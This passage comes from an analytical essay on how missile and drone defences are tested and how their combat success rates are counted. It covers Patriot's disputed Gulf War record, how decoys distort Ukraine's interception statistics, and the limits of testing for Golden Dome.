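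One of the agency's proposals looks weak by this standard. In 2020 it suggested backing up the midcourse system with Aegis and then THAAD. The American Physical Society points out that Aegis, which would also intercept in space, is vulnerable to the same countermeasures. Aegis would still add different hardware and more interceptors, and it destroyed an intercontinental-range target in a 2020 test under favourable conditions. THAAD would add more diversity because it can intercept inside the atmosphere, but nobody has tested it against an intercontinental missile's warhead. Each THAAD battery also protects only a small area. If THAAD covers only some cities, an attacker can aim at the others, where leakage in the example would be 11.1%.

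### Testing the whole defence

A simulation of the whole defence could run far more joint trials than testers could fly. The Missile Defense Agency was developing one, but removed its funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". Accrediting the models of individual weapons can't replace a simulation of the whole defence, because each model could be accurate while the layers fail together.

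The simulation could show several layers making the same mistake only if it represented shared causes, for example by releasing one decoy and calculating how it looked to every sensor. If it instead drew each layer's result independently, with an 80% chance of success, it would only reproduce the 0.8% leakage from the multiplication, however many attacks it ran.

Aerospace America's *Guetlein Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, called its White Sands test the most complex integrated missile defence test the country had carried out. He also called it "a fraction" of what the programme must do to deliver in 2028. Companies competing to build orbital interceptors must eventually prove that their weapons work within the wider defence. That requirement is sensible, but meeting it would not show that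 the interceptors fail independently of the other layers. NDTV Profit reports that the Pentagon's plan apparently expects only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028.

Collins wants integrated tests that combine flights, ground tests and cyber tests at least every quarter. At four a year, 22 trials would take five and a half years. By then, software updates would probably have made much of the early evidence out of date. Quarterly tests will probably find many faults in the connections between systems, but they can't establish that shared errors are rare.

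Guam has a smaller version of the same problem. Its defence will put new and existing systems close together to stop cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles. In the summer of 2026, crews from four services rehearsed defending the island from every direction for the first time, mostly against simulated threats. U.S. Pacific Command's *Valiant Shield 26 Breaks New Ground in Vast Synthetic Training Environment* (2026) quotes Michael DeTrolio, a Navy warrant officer who coordinated the upper layer. He said many of the services' assumptions about how the others operate were "not correct", and that the crews could do more once they understood this.

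The exercise was for training and experiments, so it didn't measure leakage, but testing Aegis and Patriot separately wouldn't have exposed those mistaken assumptions. Collins expects Guam to have an interim defence by 2027 and its initial full capability by 2029. DOT&E wants ground tests, simulations, tracking exercises and live intercepts to fill large gaps in the data before commanders plan around the system, but it reports that the office in charge doesn't have enough test resources to fill those gaps.

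## What combat results show, and how they are counted

A war provides far more trials than any test programme. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) reports that Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, while the American midcourse system has attempted 20 intercepts in tests since 1999. The attacks also include the enemy's real decoys, so advocates of early fielding want to learn from them. But analysts can calculate an error rate only if they know what each object was and what the defence did about it. After the first war in which an army used a missile defence, analysts often knew neither and were still arguing about the results eight years later.

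### The Patriot in 1991

In the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Soviet Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) explains that Iraqi engineers had doubled the missile's range by cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300 and lengthening the fuel tanks. The modified missile was faster and less stable, and it usually broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, leaving the warhead falling ahead of a stream of debris. Iraq had built no decoys, but the Patriot batteries still had to find the warhead among the debris. The public accounts don't mention any machine learning in the Patriot's software.

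The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went after debris or false targets. Postol (1992) described video of one Patriot that apparently homed on a piece of fuel tank, probably in part because the warhead was harder to see on radar. The Army changed the software during the war to reduce false targets.

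About 80 Scuds landed in or near the two countries, and the batteries "engaged" about 44, meaning only that they fired at least one Patriot at each. Officials claimed a 100% success rate during the war, then lowered it to 96% in March 1991, 69% that May and 59% in April 1992. Only 25% of the engagements gave the Army high confidence that it had destroyed the warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9%.

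| What counts as a success | Successes in about 44 engagements | Patriots fired per success |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted, by the Army's overall score | 26 (59%) | 6 |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, with the Army's high confidence | 11 (25%) | 14 |
| Warhead destroyed or disabled, with evidence that GAO considered strong | 4 (9%) | 40 |

GAO concluded that the data to settle how many warheads the Patriot had destroyed did not exist, not that the total was only four. The Army had not routinely connected recorders to the Patriot's control units, apparently because it feared the recorders would cause malfunctions. Operators could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but they didn't routinely do so. The system could also record a kill when a Patriot exploded at up to six times the distance from which it could destroy a warhead.

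The evidence on the ground was no better. Davis's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO's earlier testimony to Congress, describes an engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia investigating about a third of the engagements there. He arrived days or weeks after each impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. In his draft report, he assumed that the Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone had found damage, although some units never looked for any. A photograph in the report, supposedly of a disabled warhead, turned out to be of a fuel tank. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

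Counting undamaged ground as a success also requires knowing what would have happened without the Patriot. The House committee found that some Scuds that nobody had shot at also broke up and landed as duds. If one warhead in five failed by itself, a defence that hit nothing would get credit for about nine kills in 44 engagements.

The two allies would have disagreed even with perfect data, because they defined success differently. The Army counted a warhead as a success if the Patriot pushed it away from the defended area, while an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Army claimed success in 40% of the engagements over Israel, or about six. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said there had been at most one success.

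### What television could show

Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis looked for better evidence in television footage. A Scud at high altitude moves about 70 metres between one video frame and the next, and a Patriot has to explode within five to ten metres of the warhead. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objected that a direct hit would therefore look like a miss, because the Scud would have moved on before the next frame. Postol and Lewis allowed for this by calling an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three frames' travel away from the Scud. Even if the Scud had moved for a full frame since the explosion, the Patriot would have missed by at least

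(3 − 1) × 70 = 140 metres

Postol told Congress that all but two to four of roughly 25 attempts had missed by hundreds of metres or more. GAO (1992) separately reported that experts from universities, industry and government considered the footage unreliable for counting hits and misses. Sullivan and colleagues later reviewed the technical objections and rejected most of them. *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999) disputed that review. Robert Stein was an engineer at Raytheon, which built the Patriot.

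The method is more convincing for misses than for kills. An explosion 140 metres away can't have destroyed a warhead, but one that overlaps the warhead on the screen may still have been too far in front of or behind it. The videos can therefore put an upper limit on kills in the engagements they cover. GAO's four well-supported kills are close to a lower limit for the whole war.

### What a combat record has to contain

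To count combat results, analysts need the true identity of each object and a log of those that crews ignored, just as they do to learn from use. They also need to know how many real threats and decoys an attack contained, and they need a rule for scoring a decoy that was shot down.

The 2003 Iraq war shows why it matters when crews hold fire. The Army claimed a perfect record for the Patriot, with nine intercepts. In *Patriot hype patriot reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information points out that the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches, including one missile that blew itself up. The perfect record covers only the missiles that crews engaged. Dividing the nine intercepts by all 23 launches gives 39%, but this counts every missile the crews left alone as a failure, even if it was heading for empty desert. To judge the crews' decisions, analysts would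 need to know where the other 14 missiles were going and what the crews saw on their screens.

How decoys are counted can matter even more. Suppose an enemy sends 100 armed drones and 200 decoys, and the defenders shoot at everything, bringing down all the decoys but only 70 of the armed drones. The government can truthfully announce that it stopped 90% of the attack, although 30% of the armed drones got through.

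Now suppose the defenders have a classifier that mislabels 5% of armed drones and 5% of decoys, and they fire only at the drones it labels armed. They fire at 95 armed drones and ten decoys, and again bring down 70 of the armed drones and every decoy they fire at.

| | Shooting at everything | Shooting only at drones labelled armed |
|---|---|---|
| Drones fired at | 300 | 105 |
| Armed drones stopped | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
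| Decoys stopped | 200 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Share of all drones stopped | 90% | 27% |

The city suffers the same damage in both cases, and the classifier saves almost two thirds of the shots, but the announced success rate falls from 90% to 27%. A government that publishes only the overall rate will make good discrimination look like failure. A better report would give the share of armed drones stopped and, separately, the number of shots fired at decoys. Even then, a shot at a decoy doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong, because the crew may have fired despite a correct label.

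Outsiders can still learn something from an overall rate r if they know the share a of drones that were armed. In the worst case, every drone that got through was armed, so the share of armed drones stopped is at least

1 − (1 − r)/a

In the example, this is 1 − 0.1/(1/3), or 70%. If all the drones that got through were decoys, the true figure would be 100%.

### Decoys over Ukraine

Ukraine publishes figures almost daily, but they don't separate armed drones from decoys. In Інше ТВ's *Україна збиває до 85% російських реактивних дронів* (2026), Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says the reports count ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas on one line and jet-powered drones on another. The table combines his August estimate, from Первак's *Ігнат*, with the General Staff's November totals, from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General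 Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Ordinary Shaheds and decoys stopped |
|---|---|---|
| August | About 60% of more than 2,800 | Not given |
| 1–10 November | 83% of 1,695 | 91% of 1,824 |
| 22–28 November | 77% of 1,126 | 91% of roughly 800 |

The share of armed drones stopped can differ from the overall 91%, depending on how many of the drones are decoys. *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks* reports Ihnat's estimate from October 2025, and in May 2026 he still put the usual share of Shaheds at up to 60%. If 60% of the drones in this group are armed, Ukraine stops at least 85% of those. But in РБК-Україна's *На Київ летіло 90% дронів-імітаторів*, Ihnat describes a raid on Kyiv in which about 90% of the drones were Parodiya decoys. With that mix, Ukraine could stop 91% of all the drones but only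 one in ten of the armed ones.

The mix has probably changed since May. Ihnat said that Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones in October, according to the Kyiv Independent. If 40% of the propeller-driven drones and none of the jets were decoys, decoys made up about 22% of the total. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) still cites media reports of 50%. The estimates may cover different periods and different drones, so they don't necessarily conflict.

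Investigators can't always tell what a drone was. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronics expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, told РБК-Україна that Parodiyas are often recorded as "lost" from radar because they are hard to identify in the dark. Such a drone may have crashed on its own, so counting it as a success could credit the defence with an engine failure. Damage on the ground is harder to misclassify. In late 2024, an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News found that less than 6% of the drones hit a discernible target. But more than half of the drones at the time were decoys, so the hit rate for armed drones could have been above 12%.

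Ukraine's record also contains few deliberate decisions not to shoot. Ihnat says the defence has to respond to every kind of drone. This is sensible when interceptors are cheap and some Gerberas carry explosives, but it means the figures mostly measure how well Ukraine finds and hits drones, not how well it tells threats from decoys.

It is still mostly people who distinguish threats from decoys. Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, explains that radar guides an interceptor drone to the right area, but its operator has to identify the target through a camera. Fog, rain and low cloud make this much harder. РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026) reports that once the operator has found a target by eye, AI on some interceptors helps lock on to it and hold it. Кравченко, in *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі навчилися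 автономно збивати «Шахеди»*, describes a newer system that automates 95% of the interception, but the operator still chooses the target and could reject a decoy at that point.

Learned software has so far accounted for few interceptions. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* reports dozens of AI-assisted hits by SkyFall among thousands of interceptions in all. The combat videos that SkyFall uses for training are also a biased sample, because they show interceptions and leave out the drones that crews never found, which may look the least familiar.

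Public evidence that decoys fool automated classifiers in this war is equally thin. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should aim their deceptions at classifiers. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", though he would benefit from making a stronger claim.

Russia has also put decoys on real attack drones. *Russians mount missile decoys on Shahed drones to mislead Ukraine's air defense* reports that some Shaheds now carry imitations of the R-60, a Soviet air-to-air missile. Beskrestnov says the aim is to make several interceptor units chase what looks like an important target. He says finding a way to recognise the fakes is a current priority, which suggests that crews can't yet do it reliably. A Shahed with a dummy missile may still carry its usual warhead, so a classifier that labels it a threat is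 correct. The mistake is sending too many interceptors after it, which a count of armed drones and decoys would not record.

### The wars with Iran

American defences faced large missile attacks during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. According to DOT&E, Aegis destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, and forward-based radars tracked missiles during raids. Patriot showed "some capability" against a salvo that Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. DOT&E counts sustained operations in this war as one of the four significant new capabilities that the Missile Defense Agency tested or demonstrated that year.

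This is better evidence than a flight test that the sensors, networks, crews and interceptors can work together under attack. It is much weaker evidence about discrimination. In its public assessment, DOT&E doesn't say how many missiles Iran launched in these attacks, how many the defences engaged or how many they destroyed. It also doesn't mention decoys in these engagements. It is not publicly known whether any of the classification software used machine learning.

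An interception rate from either Iran war would raise the same questions as the Patriot's record in 2003. A government can increase its rate by leaving out missiles it allowed to fall in open country, and it may have good reasons to exclude them. It should also report how many interceptors targeted debris, because a missile can break up by design or by accident. The friendly-fire losses of 2026 prove that identification sometimes failed, but they don't show how often.

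The United States has used its own decoys against Iran. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, report that wreckage provides the clearest evidence yet of American ADM-160s in Iran. An ADM-160 is a small, unarmed aircraft that looks like a warplane on radar. Iranian crews who switch on a radar or fire at the decoy may reveal where their defences are.

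The wreckage doesn't show whether the decoy fooled anyone. Iranian gunners may have mistaken it for a warplane and shot it down, or it may have run out of fuel after they ignored it. To calculate a false alarm rate, analysts would need American records of how many decoys were launched and where, along with Iranian records of how operators and software labelled them. The two governments are unlikely to share these records. It is not publicly known whether Iran's software uses learned patterns or written rules.

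Even within one government, the people who judge a weapon may not see the data. DOT&E has not received the Army's records of Patriot in Ukraine, which might show which missiles Patriot's software confused with others and how many interceptors crews fired at each. In 1991, GAO's main problem was that nobody had recorded enough, which better equipment can fix. This time the records exist, and the Pentagon could order the Army to share them. Until DOT&E gets them, the Army is assessing its own weapon, much as Patriot's project office and manufacturer did in 1991.

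### Precise figures that soon expire

Ukraine's experience shows that even excellent access wouldn't be enough to predict future performance. The rate against jet-powered drones fell from 83% in early November, based on 1,695 drones, to 77% within three weeks. By the usual formula, the margin of error is less than two percentage points for the first rate and about 2.4 points for the second. The real margins are wider because drones in the same raid aren't fully independent trials, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole drop.

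The change earlier in the year was much larger. By Moskalenko's account, Ukraine had raised its success rate against older Shaheds to between 90% and 95%, using interceptors only slightly faster than their targets. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June, 1,500 in July and more than 2,800 in August. The new drones were too fast for most of those interceptors, and Ukraine stopped only about 60% of them in August. Analysis of the earlier raids could not have predicted that figure, because those raids included very few of the jet-powered drones that caused the drop.
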